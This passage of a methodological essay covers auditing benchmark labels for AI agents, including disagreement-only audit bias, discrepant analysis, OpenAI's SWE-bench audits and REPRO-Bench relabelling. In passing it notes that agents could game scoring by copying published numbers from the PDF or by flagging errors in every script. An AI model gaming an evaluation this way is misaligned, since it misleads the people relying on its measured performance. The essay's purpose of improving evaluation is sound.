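Suppose an auditor checks the 420 disagreements and makes no mistakes. The auditor corrects the 60 wrong labels in the top right cell, which raises the score to 64%. The 40 wrong labels in the bottom right cell remain, because the agent agreed with them and the auditor checked only disagreements. Correcting those too would turn 40 answers now scored as correct into errors and bring the score to its true value of 60%. The partial audit therefore moves the score from 2 percentage points too low to 4 percentage points too high.

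In the notation used earlier for random label noise (*A* for true accuracy, *e* for the share of wrong labels, *q* for the chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong label), a perfect disagreement-only audit gives:

score = *A* + (1 − *A*)*eq*

The added term can't be negative, so the audit never leaves the score too low. The term shrinks as the agent improves. At a true accuracy of 90%, the partial audit would move the score on the same yes/no benchmark from 82% to 91%. With yes/no items, the partial audit brings the score closer to the true accuracy once that accuracy exceeds two thirds. On a four-point scale like REPRO-Bench's, with wrong answers spread evenly, the threshold is 40%.

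Those thresholds assume that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to label errors. An agent that copies published numbers from the PDF would agree with every label that wrongly calls a paper reproducible, so an audit of its disagreements would find none of those labels.

Auditing only one agent's disagreements also biases comparisons between agents. Suppose a second agent also has a true accuracy of 60% and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If the benchmark's owners correct only the 60 labels that the first agent contradicted and then rescore both, the first gets 64% and the second 59.2%. Pooling the disagreements of many different agents reduces this problem, because a wrong label then stays hidden only if every agent agrees with it, which may well happen if the agents are built on similar models.

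Static audits by language models avoid this bias because they ignore agents' answers. Letting the auditing model see agents' runs could bring the bias back, since it might look harder for faults where an agent failed. Wang and colleagues tested for this and found that the agent had passed many of the tasks flagged in this mode. The flags therefore don't simply track failure, though failure could still influence some of them.

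### The same mistake in medical testing

In the 1990s, medical researchers argued about this bias in *discrepant analysis*, a way of evaluating a new laboratory test by comparing it with an older, imperfect one. Researchers accepted the result when the two tests agreed and ran a third test when they didn't. In a benchmark, the new test is the agent, the older test is the label, and the third test is the auditor.

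*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* shows that the procedure usually makes the new test look better than it is. The size of the bias depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on the share of abnormal specimens. Others had defended the procedure for DNA-based tests of infectious disease, claiming that it causes little bias in specificity (the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears) and is usually less biased than relying on cultures, the older method. Hadgu rejected those conclusions in *Discrepant analysis* and called the procedure unscientific.

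In the yes/no example, a partial audit can bring a score closer to the truth, as the defenders said, but only under conditions that an auditor can't verify from the disagreements alone. Verifying them would require knowing the agent's true accuracy, which the audit is meant to estimate. This is a good reason to side with the critics.

In February 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration's Center for Devices and Radiological Health convened four of its expert panels to discuss topics including how to resolve discrepant results. It later issued guidance on statistically valid ways to report studies of diagnostic tests. A more recent review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, says that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) compare discrepant analysis with alternatives for cases where no error-free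 reference exists. These include a composite standard, which combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule, and a latent class model, which treats the true condition as unknown and estimates the accuracy of all the tests together.

Studies still use this practice. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* retested only discrepant results and then reported that positive agreement had improved to 95.3%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* was more careful. A third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the study did not reclassify any result, because it had run the third test only on disagreements and that test could also be wrong.

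Benchmark auditors can show the same restraint by reporting what they found among the disagreements and keeping the original score until they have also examined some of the agreements.

### What an audit of failures supports

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows the uses and limits of searching for suspect labels. Each task in the benchmark gives an agent a description of a problem in open-source software, and the agent must change the code to fix it. Hidden tests determine whether the change is marked correct.

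OpenAI picked 138 of the 500 tasks because o3, one of its models, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of implementation. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.
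- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

If the engineers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 16.4%, are flawed. The 59.4% rate among the audited tasks can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and a task that rejects correct solutions is much more likely to be in that group.

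The audit provides no useful upper bound, because the auditors did not examine the other 362 tasks. Those tasks probably contain fewer unfair tests, since o3 solved them consistently. But overly lenient tests would be concentrated there, because they let wrong solutions pass. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found insufficient tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

The faults that auditors find also depend on which model's failures they read. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Its training data probably included details of the solutions. An audit of GPT-5.2's failures alone could have missed all 31 tasks.

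In static mode, Auto Benchmark Audit flagged major faults in 21 of the same benchmark's 500 tasks and minor faults in another 36. It flagged both of the examples above as major faults, but it missed at least 25 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers identified, even if all 57 tasks it flagged were among them. A short list of flags from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a benchmark is sound.

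### Adding a random sample of agreements

The remedy is to check both the disagreements and a random sample of the items on which the agent and the label agree. In the yes/no example, 40 of the 580 agreements (6.9%) have wrong labels. If the auditor checks 100 agreements at random and finds 7 wrong labels, the estimate for all 580 is about 41. Subtracting 41 from the agent's 640 points after the partial audit gives 599, or 59.9%.

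With 7 errors in a sample of 100, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3.4% to 13.7%, which puts the agent's true accuracy between 56% and 62%. This range excludes the 64% that the partial audit produced. The sample corrects the overall score but doesn't identify every wrong label, so about 33 would still be in the benchmark.

Often the auditor will find no errors in the sample. That doesn't show that there are none. If a share *p* of the agreements have wrong labels, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence. For large samples it is close to 3/*n*. The limits are higher if the auditor finds one error:

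| Agreements checked | Upper limit if none is wrong | Upper limit if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Checking a random 59 of the 362 unexamined tasks in SWE-bench Verified would have made the estimate of its flaw rate much more precise. If the engineers had found no faults in those 59, at most about 5% of the 362, or 18 tasks, would plausibly be flawed. With the 82 known cases, the rate for the whole benchmark would then be between 16.4% and about 20%.

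Sampling helps less with a benchmark as small as REPRO-Bench. If a strong agent matches 90 of the 112 labels, an auditor might check 30 of those 90 and find nothing wrong. The table slightly overstates the uncertainty here because the auditor has seen a third of all the agreements, but an exact calculation shows that as many as seven of the 90 labels could still be wrong. That is as many as Zhang and colleagues changed in the whole benchmark. To get the limit down to two, the auditor would have to check about 60 of the 90. At that point it makes more sense to check them all, so reviewing all 112 instances was the right decision.

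Dong and colleagues offer a practical model for larger audits. Two language models from different companies labelled all 150 runs. Human reviewers then checked all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, plus a random 30 of the 76 on which they agreed. The reviewers did not see the models' answers, which matters because a reviewer who knows that an agent and a label agree may be inclined to accept the answer without checking it. For REPRO-Bench, an auditor could mix agreements and disagreements in one list and hide both the agent's score and the existing label until the reviewer has chosen a score.

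The sample in that audit includes cases where the two models agreed, but Dong and colleagues chose only runs that the benchmarks had scored as failures. They state that their 15.3% applies to failures and that wrongly accepted runs would need a separate audit.

Reviewers can also fail to recognise wrong labels in a random sample. The limits in the table assume that they recognise every one they check, which may be reasonable for a yes/no fact. But a REPRO-Bench score of 2 can depend on how serious a coding error is, so two careful reviewers may read the same report and disagree on the score.

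## Deciding whether a label is wrong, and relabelling it

A suspect label is wrong if the evidence about the paper, the public package and the listed items supports a different score, because the agent's question covers only those. The agent's answer is not evidence, however capable the agent is, because the label is used to grade that answer. The auditor can still use the agent's log to find files to check.

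### What counts as evidence

The auditor can read the reproduction report, inspect the package, rerun the code, and ask the reproducers or the original authors. It makes sense to take these steps in that order because each takes more effort than the last. Reading the report may be enough. Rerunning the code can require an old version of Stata, and people who wrote a report three years ago may not reply.

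The cheapest source isn't always the one to trust, though. Which one should prevail depends on what is in dispute.

An auditor can settle a dispute about whether a file exists by searching the whole package. Hu and colleagues describe a case where two data files, BGLM_Data.dta and DuvEq-12-24-50.txt, were in the package but not in the folder where the code runs. Two agents looked no further and concluded that the data were missing. A hurried auditor could make the same mistake and change a label that was right.

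If the dispute is about whether the numbers match, rerunning the code gives the most direct evidence, but one run may not be enough. Alizadeh and colleagues ran the code for one figure three times and got 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38 for the same value. A test statistic in another paper came out as 3.73, 3.74 and 3.73. An auditor of REPRO-Bench who ran the code only once might mistake such a difference for a reporting error and give the paper a 3. Auditors should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference still counts as a match.

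A failed run is also weaker evidence than a successful one. Code that prints the published numbers reproduces them, but a crash may be caused by the auditor's computer. People make mistakes even with working code, as Breznau and colleagues found with 85 teams, so an auditor who gets different numbers should have someone else try before changing the label.

Running the code can't settle a dispute about whether the code is correct. Hu and colleagues cite a study of housing discrimination in which the code assigned zero to both people recorded as white and people recorded as "other". The main findings changed significantly when the reproducers fixed this. The faulty code would presumably still print the published tables, so an auditor who only ran it would miss the error. In this case the reproduction report is more reliable than a rerun, and the auditor can check it by reading the relevant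 lines of the script.

The reproducers are the best source on what they meant, which files they had and which items a complaint affects. The original authors can say whether the package has changed since. Both have some stake in the verdict, so it is safer to ask them factual questions, such as "Did this error affect Table 2?", than to ask whether the paper deserves a 2 or a 4.

The auditor can't get the missing threshold between a 1 and a 2 from any of these sources, so they have to write one down before reviewing any instances and apply it to all of them.

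### Choosing the correction

Once the evidence is in, the auditor can choose a correction by going through these steps in order:

1. If the agent's answer was right and the scoring program rejected it, regrade the answer and leave the label alone. This happened with some CORE-Bench tasks.
2. If the evidence can't support any verdict on a listed item, remove the item.
3. If the label describes problems with results that are not on the list, narrow its scope to the listed items.
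4. If the evidence on the listed items supports one different score, relabel the instance.
5. If the evidence fits the present score, keep it, and mark it as disputed if another score fits equally well.

Suppose an instance has a label of 2 and lists Table 2, Table 3 and Figure 1. The reproducers matched both tables exactly and found a small coding error that affects only an appendix table. Nothing in the package produces Figure 1, and the reproducers did not manage to produce it either. The auditor removes Figure 1 at the second step and narrows the label at the third, which changes the label to 4. Relabelling is unnecessary because nobody misread the evidence.

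The auditor must remove items before deciding whether a label is wrong, because removing one can change the correct score for the rest. If the only rounding error in a paper is in a table that the auditor removes, a label of 3 should become a 4. Zhang and colleagues report that removing items changed no labels in REPRO-Bench-S. That is plausible for six instances, but the auditor needs to check each time items are removed.

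The fourth step requires *one* different score because evidence against the old label doesn't establish which new one is right. Sometimes two other scores fit the evidence. For example, a paper labelled 4 might have a flaw that could count as either a coding error or a display error, so its score could be 2 or 3. Choosing one would replace a wrong label with a guess. The auditor can instead accept both scores, or leave the instance out of the accuracy figure until someone settles the question.

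### When the data are missing

REPRO-Bench has no score for "cannot be judged", so the right score is unclear when a package lacks the data. It could be 1, because nobody can regenerate the findings from the package. Or there may be no right score, because nobody has tested the findings.

A 1 means that the "major findings are irreproducible", but a study of confidential tax records might reproduce perfectly for anyone with access. If the reproducers got the data from the authors and matched every table, a 1 would also contradict the report that the label is supposed to summarise. There is still some case for a 1, because the agent has to assess the paper with the package it receives, and a journal that requires working packages would regard missing data as a failure.

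The bigger problem is that an agent can match a label of 1 by failing for an unrelated reason. PaperRepro often gave a 1 because it could not set up the software. An agent that stops there will also answer 1 when the data are missing, and will be marked correct even though it never noticed they were missing.

Alizadeh and colleagues avoid this by using "No Data" as the correct answer when data are missing. They apply it to single results instead of whole papers. One of the papers they use studies cheating in online surveys with a German and an American sample, but only the German data are in the repository. The agent should answer 0.236 when asked what proportion of the German sample cheated on at least one item, and "No Data" when asked the same about the American sample. Another paper, on sexist comments in teams, comes with cleaned time series that are enough to compute one published average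 but not the main comparison between conditions. A single score for either paper would hide which results an agent can check.

Where material was missing, Zhang and colleagues appear to have removed the unsupported items from some instances and changed the label of others, very probably to a 1. Applying both methods strictly would give odd labels, because a paper with material for only one of its five tables could get a 4 once the other four tables are removed, while a paper with material for none would get a 1.

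"Cannot be judged" is the better reading of REPRO-Bench's wording, and a new benchmark should offer it as an answer. Adding it to an existing benchmark is harder, because the agents already tested never had the option. For REPRO-Bench, it is more practical to state in the instructions that missing data mean a score of 1, since an agent can follow either convention if it knows which one applies. The affected instances should also be marked so that anyone can calculate accuracy without them.

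### The four relabelled instances

Zhang and colleagues relabelled instances 20, 46, 89 and 105. They don't specify which of these had missing data or dependencies and which had scores that conflicted with the evidence, and they don't print the old and new scores side by side. But the totals reveal a good deal:

| Score | REPRO-Bench | REPRO-Bench-S | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | +2 |
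| 2 | 36 | 30 | −6 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| 4 | 48 | 51 | +3 |

Scope alignment accounts for the other three of the seven changed labels (instances 6, 51 and 54). Six of the seven had been 2s, and the number of 2s fell by six, so the seventh moved from one of the other three scores to another.

At least two of the seven labels became 1s. These should be among the four relabelled papers, because narrowing a label removes problems from consideration, which shouldn't lower the score. The totals allow at most three new 1s, and three only if an old 1 moved up. So two or three of the four relabelled papers are now 1s, and the rest are 3s or 4s.

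That fits the reasons Zhang and colleagues give and the two cases of missing material that prompted their audit. Those cases are very probably the two papers whose labels changed to 1.

If so, half of the relabelling depends on treating a result as irreproducible when material is missing. Zhang and colleagues were surely right that the old labels were a problem, since an agent can't confirm a result without the data behind it. It is less certain that 1 is the right replacement. If a missing dependency means missing software, it is a weaker reason for a 1 than missing data, because the agent may install whatever it needs. Missing software justifies a 1 only if it is no longer available anywhere or no longer works.

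The remaining one or two cases are the clearest kind of relabelling, where the annotators gave a score that the evidence contradicts. An outsider could confirm them quickly with the old score, the new score and the passage in the reproduction report that the new score is based on. Comparing the two versions of the benchmark gives both scores, but not Zhang and colleagues' reason for the change.

### Who reviews, and what they may see

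The three experienced programmers who independently reviewed REPRO-Bench's candidate problems resolved their disagreements by discussion.

The reviewers' programming experience suits much of the work, since it takes a programmer to determine whether any script in a package of 142 files produces Table 3. It helps less with deciding whether an inconsistent gender variable matters to a finding about public opinion, which is a question for a social scientist. The reviewers could rely on social scientists' reports for that, so their background doesn't make the corrections wrong, but corrections involving missing files deserve more confidence than those involving severity.

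Independent review is better than REPRO-Bench's labelling process, in which the checkers started from the lead author's proposal. But Zhang and colleagues don't mention hiding either the existing label or the reason someone questioned it from the reviewers. If all three reviewers start from "this 4 looks wrong because the data are missing", their judgments are less independent than they seem.

They also published no agreement statistic for these decisions, so readers can't tell an obvious correction from a close one, though the omission doesn't suggest that the reviewers disagreed much. A single statistic would have been of limited use with only 13 instances. Even if all three reviewers had agreed immediately on every one, a disagreement rate of up to 21% on similar cases would still be plausible. A small table of the three initial scores for each instance would be more informative.

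On a larger sample an agreement statistic is worth having. *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with data about the Earth system, includes a simple example. Two annotators independently decided whether to accept or reject 50 randomly chosen candidate tasks. They agreed on 44, or 88%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

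where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator had given the same mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here it was 0.694, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 61% agreement.

The same 88% would be more impressive on REPRO-Bench's four-point scale. Two people who assigned scores at random, in the proportions of the original labels, would agree only 32% of the time, so 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.82. An auditor should therefore publish both the percentage agreement and kappa, and preferably the full table of who gave which score, since two people can agree on most scores but often disagree about the 2s.

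*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that fine distinctions cause many more labelling errors than coarse ones. The benchmark contains 1,000 records of agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe. Each unsafe record also has labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the harm. Five reviewers audited the whole set before its release. They changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but made 165 corrections to the detailed labels, affecting 129 of the 497 unsafe records. The original labels came from an automatic process, not human reports, so these rates don't carry over to REPRO-Bench. Still, the contrast resembles the one in REPRO-Bench, where most of the wrong labels were 2s.

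Li and colleagues also ran an agreement study, because a correction pass can't show whether a second group of reviewers would make the same corrections. REPRO-Bench-S has had a correction pass but no agreement study.

A more serious concern is that the people who corrected REPRO-Bench had also built PaperRepro, which they then tested on the corrected version. They knew what their agent tended to get wrong, and its disagreements with the labels had prompted the audit. PaperRepro matched seven more labels on REPRO-Bench-S than on the original, while the three older agents gained one or two each. The larger gain could come from honest corrections, if PaperRepro was right more often than the other agents, or from reviewers more readily accepting arguments that favoured their own system, and the totals can't show which.

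People who build agents are often the ones who discover bad labels, so barring them from audits would be a mistake. It would be enough for them to give the suspect instances to reviewers who have no agent in the test, using a mixed list that hides the labels and agents' answers, as suggested earlier. The reviewers would work from the paper, the listed items, the reproduction report and the package, and write down a score and the evidence for it before seeing each other's scores. They could then look at everything, since they might find something in an agent's log that they had missed, but they would have to give a reason for any change.

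### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI used a similar sequence of steps on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed.

An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then ran two parallel reviews of these tasks. In one, agents based on Codex examined each task several times with access to its code, so that they could run the tests and check whether the surrounding code cleared up an apparent ambiguity. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers, trained on the types of fault and on borderline cases,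 reviewed each task. They formed a judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automatic analysis. Disagreements and uncertain cases went to further review.

The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

The two reviews could disagree about many individual tasks even though their totals are fairly close. The engineers judged at least 49 tasks broken that the agents and researcher judged acceptable. If those were the only differences, the reviews would agree on 237 of the 286 tasks, or 83%. But much of that agreement could be chance, because both reviews called most of the tasks broken, and kappa would be only 0.51. Any further differences would lower kappa.

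The engineers and the agent review also differed on what was wrong. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories chosen in the agent review in 74% of cases. The largest gap was over tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The 74% may overstate how often the two would agree independently, because the engineers could consult the automatic analysis before choosing their final labels.

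Seeing the evidence first kept the engineers from copying the filter's reasoning, but they still knew that every task they reviewed had been flagged. OpenAI doesn't mention mixing in unflagged tasks, which would have shown how often the engineers call an ordinary task broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

This hardly mattered for OpenAI's decision to stop recommending the benchmark, which would be reasonable whether 27% or 34% of the tasks are broken. But someone repairing the benchmark would need to know which verdict is right for each of those 49 or more tasks, and correcting REPRO-Bench likewise requires the right verdict for each task.

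### Settling and recording disagreements

Two reviewers are enough for most REPRO-Bench instances, with a third added when they disagree. If someone has proposed changing a label, three reviewers are worth having from the start, because a mistaken change adds an error to the benchmark that people will tend to trust because it was presented as a correction.

When reviewers disagree, they should first find out whether they disagree about a fact or a definition. They can usually resolve a factual disagreement, such as whether a script exists, by opening the package or running the code. A disagreement about a definition, such as what counts as a minor error, will recur in other instances, so they need to agree on a general rule and recheck the instances they have already scored. Zhang and colleagues used a majority vote to rate how hard each package is to run, and discussed any disagreements.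 Voting is less suitable for a label that should follow from evidence, because two reviewers who didn't look for a missing file may outvote the one who found it.

The most senior or most stubborn reviewer can prevail in a discussion, so the record should include the scores that reviewers gave before they talked. For each changed label, it should also contain the listed items, the old and new scores, the type of correction, the passage or file that decided it, the version of the package, and any remaining dissent. Labels that the reviewers questioned but kept need the same record, because otherwise the next auditor will flag them again and repeat the work.

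## Narrowing a label to the items the agent was asked to check

Some labels are based on an accurate reproduction report but reflect a problem with a result that the agent wasn't asked to check. *Scope alignment* changes such a label to cover only the items listed in the instance, without changing the list.

The old label is the score a paper deserves given all the problems that the report establishes. The new label is the score it deserves given only the problems that affect at least one listed item. Because narrowing can only remove problems, it can raise a score or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it.

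### A constructed example

Suppose an instance lists Table 2 and Figure 1, and the reproducers match both exactly. They also find that the script for Table A4, in the appendix, drops one region's respondents by mistake. Fixing the script changes only Table A4. The annotator sees an error in the code and gives the paper a 2. Scope alignment changes the label to 4 because Table A4 is not one of the listed items.

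The effect on an agent's score depends on what it did about the error:

| What the agent did | Answer | Old label (2) | New label (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the appendix script | 4 | Wrong | Right |
| Noticed the error but set it aside as outside the list | 4 | Wrong | Right |
| Noticed the error and counted it against the paper | 2 | Right | Wrong |
| Missed the error but mistook a harmless line elsewhere for one | 2 | Right | Wrong |

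Neither label distinguishes an agent that read the script and made a sensible decision from one that never looked, or a real discovery from a false alarm. The scoring program receives only a single number, which doesn't show why the agent chose it.

### Which errors affect a listed item

The definition depends on what "affect" means. In the narrow sense, an error affects an item only if fixing it changes a listed result. In the broader sense, an error affects an item if it is in code or data that a listed result depends on, even if fixing it doesn't change the printed numbers.

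The broader reading fits REPRO-Bench better. A score of 2 is meant for flaws that leave the major findings intact, and some of those flaws change no numbers. Hu and colleagues give the example of the nuclear ban treaty study, whose code treats missing values of gender inconsistently. If that inconsistency leaves every listed number unchanged, the narrow reading would raise the study's score from 2 to 4.

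Under the broader reading, an auditor traces each listed item back through the scripts and datasets that produce it, and any error along that path counts.

Two reports from the mass reproduction show how this could work. The reproducers of a study of digital addiction rebuilt its core figures from scratch and matched them all. They also found that, for a few observations, the main measure of smartphone use did not equal the sum of its components. This had no major effect on the results, but the measure is the study's central outcome. An instance that listed the core figures should keep a label of 2.

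The other report covers a study of whether thank-you calls make donors give more. The reproducers' results matched the study's except for the constant term of one regression in an appendix table. They also found a few small coding errors that did not affect the results, including one that nothing else in the code seemed to use. If an instance listed only the main tables, the appendix difference and the unused error would both fall outside its scope. The auditor would still have to trace the other errors, because one of them might be in the code for a main table even though the report says they did not affect the results.

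### Instances 6, 51 and 54

Zhang and colleagues applied scope alignment to three instances, numbered 6, 51 and 54. Their appendix doesn't name the papers, the items or the problems, or give each instance's old and new scores.

Six of the seven labels changed in REPRO-Bench-S had been 2s, so at least two of these three were. Since narrowing can't lower a score and no label became a 2, all three must now be 3s or 4s. The benchmark's totals allow at most two new 3s, so at least one of the three became a 4. The usual change was probably from 2 to 4, as in the constructed example, because a change from 2 to 3 would require both a display or rounding problem in a listed item and a code error elsewhere.

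That is what scope alignment should produce, but it doesn't show that each change was right. To judge each change, a reader needs to know which result the complaint concerned and whether any listed item depends on the same code. Hu and colleagues included the reproduction reports in their dataset, so an outsider can check all three cases. This would be easier if the corrected version quoted the relevant passage for each one.

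### The dispute over narrowing

The definition of a 2 refers to all the provided code, so an agent that reads the whole package, finds a real error and answers 2 has followed its instructions. Scope alignment still marks it wrong. Someone who wanted help checking papers would probably prefer that agent to one that never opened the script.

Narrowing also takes the benchmark further from what human reproducers do. Hu and colleagues describe a standard procedure in which reproducers examine the data and code before they reproduce and compare the findings. This examination can reveal problems that don't show up in the comparison. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues found a computational reproducibility rate of 85% and coding errors in about 25% of the studies. If both figures are shares of papers, at least about 10% of the papers reproduced despite containing an error.

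Agents already tend to skip the examination. Hu and colleagues looked at the runs in which an agent gave a 4 to a paper labelled 1, and found that the agent had both inspected the code and compared the results in only 42% of them. If labels let agents be marked correct without reading the code, developers have less reason to fix this.

PaperRepro assesses code quality once for the whole package, not just for the items it was asked to check, and its scoring step combines that assessment with the comparison of each item. If it had detected the error in Table A4, it might well have answered 2 and lost the point under the new label. But it seldom detects such errors, and Zhang and colleagues list small code errors among its limitations. Changing a label from 2 to 4 therefore tends to raise the score of an agent that, like PaperRepro, often misses them, even when the change is correct.

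Defenders of narrowing can reply that an agent should not lose points over a question nobody asked it. The list tells the agent what to check, and a typical package contains far more code than the listed items need. SWE-bench Verified has a similar fault, since some of its tests check for features the task description never mentions.

The old labels were also a poor test of how well the agent finds errors in general, because they depended on which errors one team of reproducers had noticed. The agent couldn't know which unlisted scripts the reproducers had read, so it couldn't know which errors would count.

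This reply seems right for REPRO-Bench as it stands, but it justifies changing the instructions as well as the labels. Adding one sentence to the instructions would clarify whether the list or the definition of a 2 takes priority: "Count a code error only if a listed item depends on the code that contains it." Zhang and colleagues describe revising the labels but don't mention adding such an instruction. Without it, an agent can still lose a point on these three instances for interpreting the task reasonably.

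### Adding the missing items

An auditor can widen the question instead of narrowing the label. In the constructed example, this means adding Table A4 to the list of items to check and leaving the label at 2. This gives the agent fair notice that the table matters, and the benchmark still tests whether the agent can find the error.

Whether to narrow the label depends on whether the reproducers regenerated Table A4 in their report. If they did, the table was left off the list by mistake, and narrowing the label would hide that annotation error. If they only noticed the error while reading the script, the list is complete under the benchmark's own rule, and narrowing is the more natural choice. The published description of instances 6, 51 and 54 doesn't show which case applies.

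The extra work is modest. The auditor has to confirm that the package can produce the new item and that the report supports a verdict on it. The agents then have to run again, because their stored answers address a different question. At PaperRepro's average cost of $1.93 per instance, one run of three instances costs about $6. But rerunning older agents may be impossible if their developers never released the code or the underlying model is no longer available.

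The list of items to check can also give away the answer. If it contains four main tables and one obscure appendix table, the agent can easily guess that the appendix table is the problem. The auditor can reduce this risk by adding a few appendix tables that reproduce without trouble.

Adding items to the list works badly when the error doesn't belong to any particular result. For example, a variable that the code creates incorrectly and never uses can't be listed as a table or figure. Adding a trivial appendix result is also hard to justify, since Hu and colleagues present the list to the agent as the paper's major findings.

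### Giving each item its own label

A more thorough repair is to label every item separately and calculate the paper's score from those labels by a stated rule. If Table A4 were on the list, the example would have a 4 for Table 2, a 4 for Figure 1 and a 2 for Table A4. The scope of each label would be clear, and a later auditor could correct one without rechecking the others.

The paper's label depends as much on the rule for combining item scores as on the scores themselves. Taking the lowest score gives the paper a 2, while taking the median gives it a 4. The mean is 3.3, which makes no sense on this scale because a 3 stands for a display problem, not a midpoint between a code error and a clean result. Brodeur, Sung and colleagues got noticeably different reproducibility rates on the Social Science Reproduction Platform depending on whether they used each paper's best or worst score.

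Using the lowest item score as the paper's label matches REPRO-Bench's definitions most closely, since a single code error is enough for a 2. But a paper with 19 items has many more chances to receive a low score than a paper with one, so applying this rule strictly could tie the label to the number of items, which has almost no correlation with the original labels.

Another option is to replace the single verdict with the share of results that reproduce. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues) assessed 553 claims from 145 papers and weighted each claim by the inverse of the number of claims in its paper, so that every paper counted equally. A paper with three precisely reproducible claims out of four counted as 0.75. By this measure, 76.3 of the 145 papers, or 52.6%, were precisely reproducible. The figure rose to 72.1% under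 a looser standard, which accepted effects within 15% of the original effect or *p*-values within 0.05 of the original *p*-value. Stating a tolerance like this would also settle some of the borderline cases in REPRO-Bench.

Item labels can be as fine as a single table cell. In *Read Paper Write Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), agents reproduced results from the data and a description of the methods, and a program compared their output with the original tables cell by cell, so nobody had to judge whether a table "mostly" reproduced. Those agents never saw the paper or its results, but REPRO-Bench's agents have the PDF and could fill in the cells by copying.

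*PaperBench*, a benchmark for agents that replicate machine-learning research, breaks each paper into a rubric of separate requirements, which the paper's authors approve. One requirement might concern the method, such as which distance measure the code uses, and another a result, such as which of two algorithms earns the higher reward. The rubric gives much more information about where an agent failed, but someone has to write it and grade against it. The benchmark's best automatic judge had an F1 score of 0.83 on a separate test of grading, so automatic grading would introduce some new errors. (F1 combines the share of positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives found, and 1 is perfect.)

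Labelling every item in REPRO-Bench would require about 560 labels, an average of five per instance. The reports are available, but some describe a paper's results as a whole and don't give a verdict on each table. For those papers, the auditor would have to run the code or leave the item unlabelled. Agents would also have to return a list of scores, so none of their existing answers could be reused.

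The larger number of labels would make the results look more precise than they are. If an agent can't install the software for a package, it will probably fail on every item in that paper. The 560 answers would carry less information than 560 independent tests, so a confidence interval should treat the paper as the unit. Item scores and paper scores can also differ a lot, as Claude Code's did in the benchmark by Alizadeh and colleagues.

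All this work is hard to justify for three disputed instances. It makes much more sense for a new benchmark, where annotators have to read each report anyway and can record a verdict on each item as they go.

### Separate labels for results and code

The most direct answer to the objection is to ask separately whether the listed results reproduce and whether the code contains errors. In the constructed example, the results label would be "reproduces" and the code label would record the error in the script for Table A4. The agent that found the error would get credit for it and could still call Table 2 and Figure 1 fully reproducible.

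Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues already treat coding errors separately from computational reproducibility, so a paper can count as computationally reproducible even if its published results contain such errors. They sort the errors by the part of the analysis affected, such as the dependent variable, the main independent variable, the controls or the sample. A benchmark could use the same categories.

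Separate labels also work for cases that the four-point scale handles badly. Reproducers of a study of moral commitment reproduced it computationally but found a major coding error in the selfishness variable. Correcting the error doubled the effect and strengthened support for the original conclusion. A score of 4 would leave out the major error, a 1 would suggest that the finding had failed, and a 2 would mean that the error was minor. Two labels can record both that the published results reproduce and that the code has a major error.

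Papers where nobody reported an error are difficult, because the reproducers may have missed one. If an agent reports something new, a person has to check it before the benchmark can count it as a false alarm. It takes less work to measure how many of the known errors an agent finds and check a sample of its other reports by hand. Without these hand checks, an agent could do well by reporting a problem in every script.

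The code label should record what the error is and where it occurs, but not how serious it is, because authors and reproducers in the mass reproduction sometimes disagreed about severity.

Of the alternatives, separate labels are the best choice for a new benchmark meant to test code review as well as reproduction. They could be combined with item-level labels for the results. For REPRO-Bench, narrowing the main label and keeping the complaint in an extra field that doesn't count toward accuracy would be enough. The auditor has already read the complaint, so recording it takes a few minutes, and anyone who later wants to test code review will have a starting set of known errors.

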